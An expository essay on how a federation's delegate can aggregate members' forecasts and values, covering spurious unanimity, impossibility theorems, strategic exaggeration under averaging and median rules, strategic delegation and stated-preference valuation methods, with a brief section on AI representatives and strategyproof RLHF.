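A member's exchange rate often includes a forecast. Suppose Chloe would give up a hectare of forest for 8 thousand hens if she were certain that the egg company would free them. She thinks there is only an even chance that it will, so she tells the delegate that she needs 16 thousand. A delegate who hears only "16 thousand" can't tell that her rate would fall to 8 thousand if the company freed the hens before it cleared any trees. With that change, if a thousand hens are worth the same to every member, the group's rate would fall from 7 thousand hens per hectare to 4.33 thousand, and the delegate would accept an offer of 5 thousand hens instead of refusing it.

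Forecasts do more damage when they conflict, because every member can then want a deal that is bad for the group.

### A deal that everybody wants and that loses either way

Suppose the federation consists of only Chloe, who cares only about forest, and Ana, who cares only about hens. Chloe scores 1 point per hectare, Ana scores 1 point per thousand hens, and their weights are equal. Parliament is debating a land-use law, and the company proposes a deal whose terms depend on the result.

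| | If the law passes | If the law fails |
|---|---|---|
| Forest (hectares) | +1 | −5 |
| Free hens (thousands) | −5 | +1 |
| Total points | −4 | −4 |

Chloe thinks the law is 90 percent likely to pass, so she expects 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 points. Ana thinks it is 10 percent likely to pass, so she also expects 0.4 points. Both want the delegate to sign, so the Pareto condition requires the group to prefer signing too. But Ana and Chloe are in effect betting against each other, with the company keeping most of the stakes. Whatever parliament does, one of them will gain 1 point and the other will lose 5. A group that adds up their utilities must therefore refuse, however likely it thinks the law is to pass, unless it gives one member more than five times the weight of the other.

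*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) describes two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each man's utility is 1 for winning, −5 for dying and 0 if they call it off, so he should fight only if his chance of winning is above 83.3 percent. Each is at least 85 percent sure that he will win. They can't both have such a good chance, so if they shared one forecast, at least one of them would back out. Gilboa and colleagues claim only that society can't justify the duel by pointing to the men's agreement, not that the duel must not happen.

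Mongin called this kind of agreement spurious unanimity, because the members' opposed beliefs and opposed values cancel out. He showed that in the standard theory of choice with personal probabilities, two people will agree spuriously about infinitely many options if they disagree at all about probabilities and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways.

### Why no rule can respect every unanimous choice

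Harsanyi's theorem holds only when members agree on the probabilities. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage extended expected utility to people who assign their own probabilities to events. *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (2022) points out that one-off events, such as a hypothetical war in 2060, may not have objective probabilities, and that on Savage's approach rational people may hold different beliefs. So when members disagree about probabilities, the group can't assume that one of them has made a mistake.

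Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation*, asked whether a group could combine its members' beliefs and values separately and then maximise expected utility.

- The group's beliefs depend only on the members' beliefs.
- The group's values depend only on the members' values.
- If all members hold the same belief, the group holds it too.
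- The group satisfies the Pareto condition.

They proved that the group's beliefs must then be those of a single member, a dictator.

Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, dropped the assumption that the group combines probabilities and utilities separately. He required only that the group follow Savage's axioms, as its members do, and satisfy the Pareto condition. If that condition applies only when every member strictly prefers one option, the group must copy one member's probabilities or one member's utilities. If it also applies when some members prefer an option and the rest are indifferent, no group preference meets both requirements. Both results need technical assumptions that rule out certain overlaps between members' beliefs or values.

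Deals that involve only one value show where the conflict comes from.

1. Ana doesn't care about deals that involve only forest, so the group must follow Chloe on them. Chloe likes a deal that gains 1 hectare if the law passes and loses 8 if it fails (0.9 − 0.8 = +0.1). The group must like it too, so it must put the chance of passage above 8/9, or 89 percent.
2. Chloe dislikes a deal that gains 1 hectare and risks 10 (0.9 − 1.0 = −0.1). The group must agree, so its probability must be below 10/11, or 91 percent. Stakes closer to 1 against 9 narrow the gap until only 90 percent is left.
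3. Deals that involve only hens fix the group's probability at Ana's 10 percent in the same way.
4. The group can't hold both probabilities. Its only escape is to give one member no weight, so that the deals that matter only to her don't matter to the group.

The weaker form of the Pareto condition permits that escape, which makes the other member a dictator, and the stronger form forbids it.

### Does agreement count if the reasons conflict?

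In response to this result, most writers keep expected utility and give up the Pareto condition. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015, written in 1997) argues for this without relying on the theorem. Someone who judges on behalf of a group needs reasons for preferring one option. People's preferences alone aren't reasons, since people may prefer something out of taste or without having thought about its effects. So the judge has to look at the members' reasons for their preferences. In a case of spurious unanimity those reasons conflict, and the Pareto condition doesn't determine which should prevail.

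His example is a bridge between a poor, traditional country and a rich, fast-growing neighbour. Some citizens want the bridge because they expect it to end the old way of life. The others want it because they expect it to bring a little convenience and leave the old way of life intact. He concludes that an international organisation shouldn't base its case for funding the bridge on their agreement. The bridge may still be a good idea, since one group's reasons may turn out to be good.

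Mongin thinks the argument also applies when everybody agrees about the facts. Suppose the bridge will certainly bring convenience and destroy the old way of life. One group welcomes the destruction and puts up with the convenience, while the other does the reverse. Mongin denies that their shared support for the bridge binds anyone. This is harder to accept, because it would also deny authority to an ordinary compromise in which Ana gets her hens, Chloe gets her forest, and each tolerates the other's gain. Both members of such a compromise get what they expected, whereas in the deal about the law at least one of them is badly wrong about what she will get.

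A serious objection is that the forest and the hens are the members' concern, so if both vote to sign, a delegate who refuses is overruling them for their own good. Mongin largely accepts this for decisions. Under democratic principles, citizens should get what they unanimously decide, and he doubts that spurious agreement is reason enough to question those principles. But he objects to treating a preference as a decision. If a delegate only calculates from Ana's and Chloe's answers that both would want the deal, they haven't made a decision for the delegate to respect. If the delegate asks them to vote, they should first hear that they are counting on opposite results.

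A more radical defence of the Pareto condition denies that anyone can identify spurious agreement. Chloe accepts forest bets at up to 9 hectares against 1, which fits a 90 percent belief that the law will pass. The same bets fit a 75 percent belief equally well if a hectare would be worth three times as much to her once the law had passed, perhaps because the law would protect the land around it. Dietrich (2021) reports in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* that the economist Yves Sprumont has taken such a view, on which only choices count. This view is not very persuasive for a delegate who can talk to the members, because Chloe can say what she expects parliament to do.

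### Weaker Pareto conditions

Gilboa and colleagues apply the Pareto condition only when all members agree on the probabilities of an option's outcomes. They prove that a group satisfies this version exactly when its utility function is a weighted sum of the members' utility functions and its probabilities are a weighted sum of the members' probabilities. With equal weights, the federation puts the chance of the law passing at 50 percent and refuses the deal. The theorem allows the two sets of weights to differ, so a member who knows parliament well can have more weight in the forecast without having more weight in the choice between forest and hens. The drawback is that the delegate will sometimes refuse deals that every member wants.

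Mongin doubts that probabilities deserve this much trust even when members agree on them. Suppose an urn holds 99 black balls and 1 white one. Ana and Chloe each draw a ball in private and put it back, and the delegate asks each how likely it is that the number of white balls drawn is even. Both answer 1 percent. Each would give that answer only if she had drawn the white ball, so the number is two, which is even. Yet any average of their answers is 1 percent. Each could have worked out the truth if she had heard the other's answer. Members should therefore share their evidence before a delegate combines their forecasts.

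Averaged probabilities also cause trouble when news arrives. Suppose parliament might not vote on the law at all, and the members forecast as follows.

| | Law passes | Law fails | No vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chloe | 72% | 8% | 20% |
| Ana | 2% | 18% | 80% |
| Plain average | 37% | 13% | 50% |
| Geometric mean, rescaled to total 100% | 18.75% | 18.75% | 62.5% |

Today a delegate who uses the plain average gives the law a 74 percent chance (37/50) of passing if there is a vote. Once parliament schedules the vote, Chloe's forecast becomes 90 percent and Ana's 10, so their average is 50. The company can exploit this change by first offering a contract that gives the federation 1 hectare if the law passes, takes 2.5 from it if the law fails, and lapses if there is no vote. The delegate signs because the contract's expected gain if there is a vote, 0.74 − 0.26 × 2.5 hectares, is positive. When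 parliament schedules the vote, the delegate expects to lose 0.75 hectares on the contract and will give up 0.7 to cancel it. The company risks nothing and may gain 0.7 hectares.

The geometric mean avoids this. It gives the law a 50 percent chance if there is a vote, both before and after the news. Dietrich proves that, with three or more possible states of the world, a group that meets certain conditions must add up its members' utilities with weights and combine their probabilities by a weighted geometric mean. The group must maximise expected utility, update its beliefs by Bayes' rule (the standard rule for learning from evidence) and not react abruptly to small changes in its members' views. It need satisfy the Pareto condition only when members agree on every probability, including those that don't affect the options at hand.

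He weakens the condition so far because members can agree on a forecast for opposite reasons. Some people might expect Brexit to hurt the British economy because they believe government advisers said it would and tell the truth, and others because they believe the advisers denied it and are usually wrong. But his version protects very few agreements. The geometric mean has flaws too. If a member's forecast has any weight and gives an outcome zero probability, the group's forecast does too. The result can also depend on how the group divides up the possibilities. If the delegate merges "law fails" and "no vote" into one outcome, the chance of passage falls from 18.75 to 18.6 percent.

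In *Robust Social Decisions*, Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2016) let members be unsure of their own forecasts. Each member has a range of plausible probabilities and clearly prefers an option only if it is better under all of them. The group must follow the members when they all clearly prefer the same option. To do so without ignoring anyone, it may use only probabilities that every member finds plausible. In their example, the French government puts the chance of 4°C of global warming under some climate policy at between 10 and 50 percent, and the British government puts it at between 40 and 60 percent. The European Commission must then use probabilities between 40 and 50 percent.

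This removes spurious agreement whenever the ranges overlap. Chloe gains from the deal on the law only if passage is more than 83.3 percent likely, and Ana only if it is less than 16.7 percent likely. If both find some probability plausible, at least one of them will no longer clearly want the deal. But if the ranges don't overlap, the group must again give some member no weight. Danan and colleagues offer a weaker condition that applies only when members value outcomes alike. It gives less guidance because it allows any mixture of the members' probabilities, from 10 to 60 percent in the climate case.

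Two papers from 2025 suggest that the full condition cannot be salvaged. Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, lets members regard some probabilities as more plausible than others. The group still has to ignore somebody unless all members share a most plausible forecast. If Chloe's single most plausible figure were 50 percent and Ana's were 51, the group would have to ignore one of its members.

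Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, show that the Pareto\* condition, which protects doubts that members share about values, fails for doubts about facts. Two politicians, Ann and Bob, both put the chance of some event at between 20 and 80 percent. Under a proposed reform, Ann would gain 30 points if the event happens and lose 70 if it doesn't, while Bob would lose 70 if it happens and gain 30 if it doesn't. Neither can say that the status quo is at least as good as the reform, because Ann expects to gain 10 points from the reform if the chance is 80 percent, and Bob expects to gain 10 if it is 20 percent. Pareto\* therefore stops the group from saying so either, although Ann and Bob would lose a combined 40 points whether or not the event happens. So agreement can be spurious even when members have identical beliefs, if those beliefs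 are vague. Kurata and Nakamura respond by limiting the condition to members with the same tastes.

Danan and colleagues describe two conditions that a delegate can use as quick tests of a deal. The no-betting condition, from Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, approves a deal that all members want if there is a single forecast under which they would all gain. The deal about the law fails because no such forecast exists. Suppose the company improves the terms, so that the member who loses is down only 0.5 points instead of 5. Chloe then gains if passage is more than 33 percent likely and Ana if it is less than 67 percent likely, so both gain at 50 percent and the deal passes. A stricter condition requires every member to gain under every member's forecast. The improved deal fails it, because Ana would expect to lose 0.35 points if Chloe were right. The no-betting condition seems better for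 a delegate, because the improved deal is worth a total of 0.5 points whatever parliament does, so the group has no reason to turn it down.

### Asking for values and forecasts separately

All these proposals except full respect for unanimous choices require knowing what members value separately from what they expect. The delegate should therefore ask about outcomes that are certain, such as "How many hens, already out of their cages, would make up for a hectare that is definitely gone?", and ask separately about facts, such as "How likely is the company to free the hens?"

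If the value of an outcome depends on events, as in the example where Chloe cared more about forest once the law had passed, the delegate can ask what bet she would accept if the odds were known. Suppose the law had a 50 percent chance of passing, and Chloe would gain 1 hectare if it passed. If she values a hectare equally in both cases, she would risk losing at most 1 hectare if the law failed. If she values it three times as much after passage, she would risk up to 3. Mongin, in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, describes a formal version of this method by Karni, Schmeidler and Vind. He warns that people may find it meaningless to say what they would prefer if they held someone else's beliefs. The economist Jacques Drèze objected that the method relies on what people say instead of what they do.

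Separate answers about facts and values are easier to use with some views of the group's exchange rate than with others. They fit naturally with adding up utilities, because that calculation needs a probability for each outcome anyway. They also fit well with 0–1 scales, but a federation that used equal-variance scales would have to settle its forecasts before it could set the scales.

Stated rates also work if the questions are about guaranteed outcomes, but the group then needs a separate rule for combining members' forecasts. The median isn't always suitable. If three members each give 80 percent to a different one of three outcomes and 10 percent to each of the others, the median for every outcome is 10 percent, so the medians add up to 30 percent instead of 100. A delegate with a range of rates can also use a range of probabilities, and sign only agreements that are good for the group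 at every rate and probability in those ranges.

Methods that ask members to pay for or vote on whole deals do worse. If a point were worth €1 to both Ana and Chloe, each would offer €0.40 for the deal about the law, and the pivot mechanism would accept it. In a quadratic vote on the deal, all the votes would be in favour. Inferring a representative agent from a group's past choices has the same problem, because we can't tell from the choices which forecasts led to them.

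The delegate can also draft terms that make the forecasts irrelevant. The company could free the hens before it touches the forest, which would address Chloe's doubts about its honesty. If parliament is about to vote, the delegate can wait, because once the result is known, either Chloe or Ana will want to refuse the deal.

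## Whether members tell their own delegate the truth

Asking members about values and forecasts separately helps only if they answer honestly, and they may have two reasons not to. The first is to pull the group's rate towards their own. Chloe wants the delegate to hold out for 16 thousand hens per hectare, so she may claim to need 30. The second is to get more out of the company. Ana would settle for 1 thousand hens but would much prefer 18, so she may also overstate what she needs. A rule that stops one kind of exaggeration may not stop the other, because members compete with each other over the group's rate but may all gain from bluffing the company.

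### Exaggeration under averaging

Suppose the delegate takes the plain average of the members' rates, in thousands of hens per hectare, and each member wants the result to be as close as possible to their own rate. Ana's rate is 1, Ben's is 4 and Chloe's is 16, so honest answers average 7. Ana reports 0 instead to lower the average. Chloe then reports 44, which brings it to 16. Ben responds by cutting his report to 0, and Chloe raises hers to 48. Now nobody can gain by changing their answer, since Ana and Ben can't go any lower and the average is already the rate Chloe wants.

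This assumes that the federation's form accepts a number as high as 48. With other limits, the members' best reports settle as follows.

| Highest report the form accepts | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Group's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 2 | 10 | 4 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 6.67 |
| 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 10 |
| 64 | 0 | 0 | 48 | 16 |

For any limit between 12 and 48, the group's rate is a third of the limit, so whoever designs the form sets the exchange rate. Under a limit of 20, for example, the rate would stay at 6.67 even if Ben came to care more about forest and his true rate rose from 4 to 6.

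Renault and Trannoy (2003), in *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule*, proved that averaging always leads to one such result. Members whose own rate is above it report the maximum, and those whose rate is below it report the minimum. Only a member whose rate equals the result may report something in between. They also showed that the result is a median. For three members with equal votes, it is the median of their true rates and two fixed numbers, at one-third and two-thirds of the limit. These fixed numbers act as phantom voters, but the group does not choose their positions. With a limit of 20, the five numbers are 1, 4, 6.67, 13.33 and 16, so the result is 6.67.

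The choice of unit matters even more when members misreport than when they are honest. In hectares per thousand hens, Ana wants the highest number. If the form accepts a report of 3, she enters it, the others enter 0, and the average is 1, her own rate. So a plain average with a generous limit on reports gives Chloe the rate she wants in one unit and Ana the rate she wants in the other.

The geometric mean does better. If the form accepts any rate from one-thousandth to 1,000, Ana reports the minimum and Chloe the maximum. Their reports cancel out, so Ben gets his true rate of 4 by reporting 64. With these exaggerated reports, the geometric mean equals the median of the three true rates.

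Averaging can still help a divided group, even when everybody exaggerates. In the divided federation, with 51 members at a rate of 1 and 50 at 16, the median is 1. With reports limited to 20, averaging gives 9.9 if members exaggerate and 8.4 if they are honest. Renault and Trannoy argue for averaging with the example of a community dividing money between Arabic and Hebrew schools. If everybody cares about only one kind of school, majority voting funds only the larger group's schools. They add that a cap on votes may be necessary to stop a minority from pulling the result too far.

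In large groups, the scale also limits the distortion. *Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation* (Renault and Trannoy, 2011) shows that if members' true opinions average 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, the average of their strategic reports lies between about 30 and 70, while the median could be anywhere. A result of 70 requires about 70 percent of members to report 100, and they do so only if they want at least 70, so the true average can't be much below 49. But unlike a budget share, an exchange rate has no natural maximum, so the group has to choose one.

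### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

In the 1970s the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that under nearly every voting rule, members can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. Suppose a group has to choose one of at least three options, members may rank the options in any order, and every option wins under some set of ballots. Then the only strategyproof rule is a dictatorship, in which one member always gets their favourite. Gibbard's version also covers ballots on which members score the options.

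Members can't gain by misreporting their preferred rate when the group takes the median, because single-peaked preferences rule out some rankings, such as one that puts a rate of 4 below both 1 and 16. Packages of forest, hens and promises don't fall in a single order as rates do, so a delegate who chooses among them by adding rescaled utilities can't rely on the same restriction to keep members honest.

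In one menu, the company offers 5 thousand hens for a hectare and also proposes to spare 10 hectares if it can put 100 thousand hens back in cages. Honest members give these scores on 0–1 scales.

| | Original offer | No deal | Caging proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0.957 | 0 |
| Ben | 1 | 0.984 | 0 |
| Chloe | 0 | 0.155 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 2.096 | 1 |

As before, the delegate chooses no deal. But if Ana pretends that no deal is as bad for her as the caging proposal, the total for no deal falls to 1.139 and the offer wins. Chloe could respond by scoring no deal at 1, and Ben could then score it at 0. Once all three exaggerate this way, every score is 0 or 1 and shows only which options each member is willing to support.

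Members can manipulate variance normalisation in the same way, but with a different lie. If everyone reports honestly, the rescaled offer beats no deal by 0.09 for Ana and 0.04 for Ben and loses by 0.35 for Chloe, so the delegate again chooses no deal. Ana can increase her gap between the offer and no deal to 2.45 by claiming that the caging proposal lies exactly halfway between them in value. This lie is riskier for her, because it raises the score of a proposal she hates.

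If the delegate uses the rescaled utilities to set an exchange rate, with 10 hectares and 10 thousand hens at stake, Ana gains by claiming to care only about hens, and Ben and Chloe gain by claiming to care only about forest. If all three do this, both recipes give a rate of 2, compared with 2.95 and 2.64 when everyone is honest. Rescaling limits the damage, because even Chloe's most extreme claim counts for no more than one full budget of points.

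In *Strategic Voting and Nomination* (2013), Green-Armytage used computer simulations to compare eight rules for choosing a single winner. Range voting, in which voters score each option on a fixed scale and the highest total wins, was among the four most vulnerable to strategic voting. It is close to the 0–1 recipe, since voters who use the whole scale do the rescaling themselves.

### How much people exaggerate

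In laboratory experiments, many people exaggerate, but few do so exactly as theory predicts. In *A Two-Party System under the Proportional Rule is Possible* (De Sinopoli, Iannantuoni and colleagues, 2018), 168 students in Milan each played 25 rounds in groups of 21. The computer gave each student a position from 0 to 20, everyone chose a number in that range, and the average was the result. Students earned more the closer the result was to their position. Theory predicts that students with positions below 10 will choose 0 and those with positions above 10 will choose 20.

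Among students who knew how positions were spread across the group, 44.4 percent of choices fitted that prediction, 8.9 percent were honest, and the rest were neither. Students near the ends of the scale made the extreme choice 58 percent of the time, compared with 23 percent for those near the centre. Half the students chose strategically more than 45 percent of the time, and seeing earlier results made students more strategic. Most participants studied economics and 38 percent had attended a course in game theory, so members of a federation might be slower to work out the strategic choice.

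Researchers disagree about what an earlier experiment on averaging found. Renault and Trannoy report that the experiment, in Marchese and Montefiori's *Strategy versus sincerity in mean voting* (2011), found no strong misrepresentation and a result between those that honest and fully strategic voting would produce. Puppe and Rollmann, in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems* (2021), cite it as in line with extreme voting.

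Puppe and Rollmann compared averages with medians when groups of five divided a budget among three projects. Medians for three projects may not add up to the budget, so the researchers scaled them up or down to fit. The scaling makes it possible again for voters to gain by lying. In one of their examples, a voter who wants a split of 20, 20 and 60 gets 12.5, 12.5 and 75 by being honest, and gets exactly what they want by asking for 35, 35 and 30.

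No participant managed to exploit such an opportunity. But under the average, they voted for extremes when the best strategy was easy to see. The adjusted median drew more honest votes than the average and produced higher total welfare, both when voters knew each other's preferences and when they didn't. Honesty was still less common than the theory predicts, even among voters who had nothing to gain by lying. A rule that members could game in principle may therefore be safe enough for a group with several values at stake, if members can't easily work out how to game it.

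A French tax gives some evidence from outside the laboratory. Firms had to pay 0.5 percent of their payroll towards training, which raised €2 billion in 2011, and could divide the money among schools and colleges as they wished. The overall division was therefore a weighted average of the splits the firms chose. Renault and Trannoy report that firms, especially small ones, typically gave everything to one institution. Firms would do this if they were exaggerating their preferences to shift the average, but giving to one institution is also less trouble.

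### Bluffing the company

Suppose the company would free at most 20 thousand hens for a hectare, and the price is halfway between the group's stated minimum and the company's limit. The price is 12 if the delegate states a minimum of 4, and 18 if the delegate states 16. All three members prefer 18, so they all gain if the delegate believes the group's rate is 16. A strategyproof rule can't remove this gain, because it only removes what a member could gain by lying alone to shift the group's decision against the others.

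If the company's limit is 10, a stated minimum of 4 gives a price of 7, which suits Ana and Ben, while a stated minimum of 16 gives no deal. The members will disagree about whether to take that risk. If the limit is either 10 or 20, Ben prefers to claim 16 when the chance of 20 is above one in three, but Ana only when it is above one in two. Ana would gain most from a deal at 7, so she would lose most if the bluff failed. Chloe always prefers to claim 16.

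The best bluff is easy to calculate if the company's limit is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 20. When the delegate raises the minimum *m* slightly, the price rises by half as much in every deal that still happens, which is worth ½ × (20 − *m*). But the delegate loses the deals that would have closed at *m*, each worth *m* − *r* to a member whose true rate is *r*. The two balance when

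*m* = (20 + 2*r*) / 3

Ana therefore wants a stated minimum of 7.33, Ben 9.33 and Chloe 17.33. All three are above the member's true rate.

The federation could take the median of these and instruct the delegate to demand 9.33, but it should not tell the delegate that a hectare is worth 9.33. A delegate who believed that would turn down a final offer of 7, which Ana and Ben would accept. The false belief would also hurt the group when it buys forest instead of selling it. If the company offered to spare a hectare in return for release from a promise to free 9 thousand hens, the delegate would agree, although Ana and Ben would both object.

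The delegate should therefore ask each member what a hectare is worth to them and, separately, what the group should demand. Members then don't need to mislead their own delegate to bluff the company, as long as the delegate can keep their answers secret and hold out convincingly for the group's demand.

### Choosing a delegate with different values

A group that doubts its delegate's ability to bluff can choose someone who really wants more. If the federation sends Chloe and lets her use her own judgment, she will refuse anything below 16 without pretending. Economists call this strategic delegation, and it applies Schelling's point about the advantage of tied hands to the choice of a delegate.

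Harstad (2008), in *Strategic Delegation and Voting Rules*, explains why some groups would do better with an enthusiastic delegate. He studies districts that send delegates to an assembly, which decides on a shared project and on payments between districts. A reluctant delegate gets better terms but is less likely to be in the majority that shares out the gains.

Suppose three federations consider a joint project worth 10 points to each. All must agree, and their delegates split the gains equally. One federation sends a delegate who values the project at only 4. The delegates then see a total of 24 points and expect 8 each, so the other two federations each give the reluctant delegate's federation 2 points. It gains 14 points and the others gain 8 each. But if two votes are enough, the two keen delegates can go ahead without the reluctant one and take, say, 5 points from the third federation,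 leaving it with a gain of 5.

Harstad concludes that groups choose reluctant delegates when the assembly requires a large majority and enthusiastic ones when it requires a small one. He points out that observers often see the EU Council, which usually needs unanimity or a large majority, as more attached to the status quo than the Commission and the Parliament. But reluctant delegates can leave everybody worse off. If all three federations sent delegates who undervalued every project by 6 points, the delegates would block a project worth 5 points to each federation. In Harstad's model, unanimity would be the best rule if groups didn't choose their delegates strategically, because it forces the assembly to take everybody's losses into account, but when they do, a somewhat smaller majority can be best.

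A group may also want a delegate more cautious than itself, to guard against other delegates' proposals. In Klumpp (2010), *Strategic Voting and Conservatism in Legislative Elections*, a randomly chosen delegate makes one proposal, and the assembly either accepts it by majority or keeps the status quo. Suppose three delegates want changes of 2, 10 and 30 units. The middle delegate accepts anything up to 20, because 20 is as far from 10 as no change is, so the delegate who wants 30 can get 20. If the middle constituency instead sends someone who wants 5, nothing above 10 can pass. The outcome is then 4.33 units on average from the 10 its voters want, instead of 6. Klumpp finds that such choices arise when constituencies differ enough, and that they can leave a majority in every constituency worse off than under a different assembly.

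*Representation in Collective Policymaking* (Gibbs and Judd, 2025) gives a reason for a group to choose a moderate delegate. In its model, an assembly bargains under simple majority rule until it agrees on a point along a line, and any agreement is better than none. A proposal passes if the median delegate accepts it. If a group replaces its delegate with a more moderate one, the median delegate can expect better proposals in later rounds and becomes readier to reject extreme ones now. Extremists on both sides then have to moderate their proposals. A group in this model never strictly prefers a delegate more extreme than itself. The paper notes that extremists can be useful in other settings, such as when policy is a weighted average of the delegates' positions. An extreme delegate helps there for the same reason that Chloe gains by reporting 48.

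So a hardliner suits a federation that faces one company alone, or one that bargains in an assembly where everyone has a veto. A federation that must first win a place in a coalition of other groups may do better with a delegate who is easier to please. All these results are theoretical, and they assume that the other side can see what the delegate wants.

Delegates also have their own interests. *Bargaining on Behalf of a Constituency* models a group that elects a representative to bargain with another party, such as a union facing a firm. It concludes that conflicts of interest between the group and its representative can cause severe inefficiency, even without the usual cause, bargainers hiding information from each other. For example, a union leader might drag out talks because signing quickly could look weak to members who can't tell how good the offer was. Hardline delegates whose members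 reward toughness are an obvious risk here.

### When the delegate is an AI system

People may keep things from an AI delegate without lying to it. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Chen, Huang and Luo, 2025) models two people whose AI representatives make a joint decision for them. Each AI starts with a default guess about what people in general want. Each person then decides how much to reveal about themselves, and the burden of revealing more rises steeply. The AI's estimate of what a person wants mixes the truth with the default, and the joint decision is the average of the two estimates.

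Members with opposed preferences reveal more than members who agree. Suppose each person's ideal decision is 3 units from the default. With the cost function that Chen and colleagues use in their simulations, two people on opposite sides of the default each reveal 89 percent of that distance, because each has to offset the other's influence. Their understatements cancel out, and the decision is the one they would have reached by speaking for themselves. Two people on the same side each reveal only 67 percent, because each relies partly on the other, so the decision is 2 units from the default instead of the 3 they both want. An AI delegate might therefore understate an unusual view that the members of a federation share.

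Chen and colleagues conclude that nobody reveals everything, but this follows largely from their assumption that full disclosure is infinitely costly. Their model also doesn't allow people to lie. Since the joint decision is an average, someone who could lie would have the same reason to exaggerate that Chloe has.

When developers train an AI system on human ratings, the main concern is lying. Training pushes the system towards the kind of answer raters say they prefer, so a rater can steer it by misreporting. Thomas Kleine Buening and colleagues, in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), proved that existing training methods are not strategyproof, meaning that raters can gain by lying, and that a single dishonest rater can do severe damage. They also proved that, in the worst case, a fully strategyproof method does k times worse than the best possible method,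 where k is the number of raters. They propose a method based on medians that is approximately strategyproof and approaches the best result as raters and data increase.

### How the six views compare

Rules that use the size of members' answers give them a reason to exaggerate. Harsanyi's weighted sum, for example, yields a weighted average of the members' rates, so Chloe can move it by exaggerating hers. Choosing the weights openly doesn't prevent this, because she can still misstate her rate. Normalisation limits how far each member can move the result but rewards all-or-nothing claims. Pivot payments make honesty each member's best policy, but credits don't if the delegate turns the totals into an exchange rate.

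When two values are at stake, the median is the best of these methods at getting members to report their rates honestly. A no-deal band with endpoints chosen by rank gives similar protection against lying, except by members who want fewer deals and claim an extreme rate. Working out a representative agent from past choices avoids asking members anything, and choices that require giving something up are harder to fake than answers on a form. But members who know the delegate is watching may still change what they buy.

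No rule on this list prevents the members from agreeing to bluff the company through their own delegate. Asking members separately about their values and their demands removes much of the reason to bluff, but whether they would then answer honestly is an open question. An experiment could settle it by giving members known exchange rates, having them report to a delegate who bargains with a real counterparty for money, and varying the rule (average or median) and whether the delegate asks one question or two. Researchers could then compare the reports with the true rates and count the deals lost under each arrangement. The experiments on averaging and medians described here paid people only for the group's decision, with no company on the other side, so they measure only members' attempts to shift the group's rate.

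## Whether members' trade-offs can be measured

Members can report their exchange rates honestly only if they have them. Ben has never had to choose between forest and hens, so he may make up a number when the delegate asks for his rate. If he says 4 but would have said 9 if asked a slightly different question, any rule for combining the members' rates will be using unreliable data.

Economists have worked on this problem for decades because governments protect many things that nobody buys. People may be willing to pay to protect a wilderness they will never visit, but their purchases don't generally show this (Carson 2012, *Contingent Valuation*). Researchers therefore run stated-preference studies, which ask people what they would give up.

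### Three ways to ask

In a contingent valuation survey, researchers ask people how much they would pay for something that isn't sold in a market, usually a public good (Lusk, 2012, *How reliable are surveys of public opinion and preference*). A question for the federation might be "Would you vote to free 5,000 hens if it added €40 to your subscription?" The researchers randomly vary the price between people to find the price at which half say yes. If that is €40 for 5,000 hens and €32 for a hectare of forest, 1,000 hens are worth €8 and the exchange rate is 4,000 hens per hectare (32/8 = 4).

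In a discrete choice experiment, people choose between options that differ in several ways. MARBEFES (2026), a guide from a European marine research project, explains that contingent valuation treats a beach as a whole, while a choice experiment treats it as a bundle of attributes. For example, members might choose between saving 3 hectares while freeing 2 thousand hens and saving 1 hectare while freeing 10 thousand. After each member has answered a dozen or so questions like this, the researchers assume that the member gives every option a score:

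score = β₁ × (hectares) + β₂ × (thousands of hens)

They also assume that the chance of choosing option A over option B is 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A)). They then find the coefficients β₁ and β₂ that make the member's answers most likely. If Ben's coefficients are 0.8 and 0.2, both options score 2.8 and he is equally likely to pick either. If the second option freed 12 thousand hens, it would score 3.2 and he would pick it 60 percent of the time. His exchange rate is the ratio of the coefficients, 0.8/0.2 = 4.

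Taking the ratio cancels out the effect of carelessness. If Ben answered more erratically, both coefficients would shrink, perhaps to 0.4 and 0.1, but the ratio would still be 4. The ratio becomes unreliable when its denominator is small. Suppose Chloe's coefficients are 0.8 and 0.05, and the second has a margin of error of 0.04. Her rate is 16, but anything from 8.9 to 80 would fit her answers. So when rates are expressed in hens per hectare, the members who most affect a plain average are the hardest to measure. Researchers can reduce the error by fitting one pair of coefficients to everybody's answers, but members who answer consistently then have more influence on the result, because their coefficients are larger.

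The time trade-off is a method for valuing health. An interviewer might ask, "Would you rather live 10 years in severe pain, or 7 years in full health?" and then change the shorter time until the person finds the two lives equally good. In *Health-Related Quality of Life of Patients with Epidermolysis bullosa and Carers*, a British study of a rare skin disease, researchers divided that time by 10, so a person who is indifferent at 7 years gives that state of health a value of 0.7. A delegate could find Ben's rate the same way, starting at 1,000 hens per hectare and raising the offer until Ben can't choose.

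### What distorts the answers

In the early 1990s William Desvousges and colleagues asked American shoppers what their households would pay for nets over waste-oil ponds to stop migrating birds from drowning. They told one group that the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, another group 20,000 and a third 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88, which is about 4 cents per bird in the smallest version and 0.04 cents in the largest.

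Some people would pay about the same for different amounts of a good, which economists call insensitivity to scope. This would make an exchange rate depend on the amounts in the question. Suppose Ben would pay €40 for any amount of forest or hens that sounds worthwhile. If the delegate asks him about 1 hectare and 4,000 hens, his rate appears to be 4,000 hens per hectare. If the delegate asks about 10 hectares and 4,000 hens, it appears to be 400 hens per hectare.

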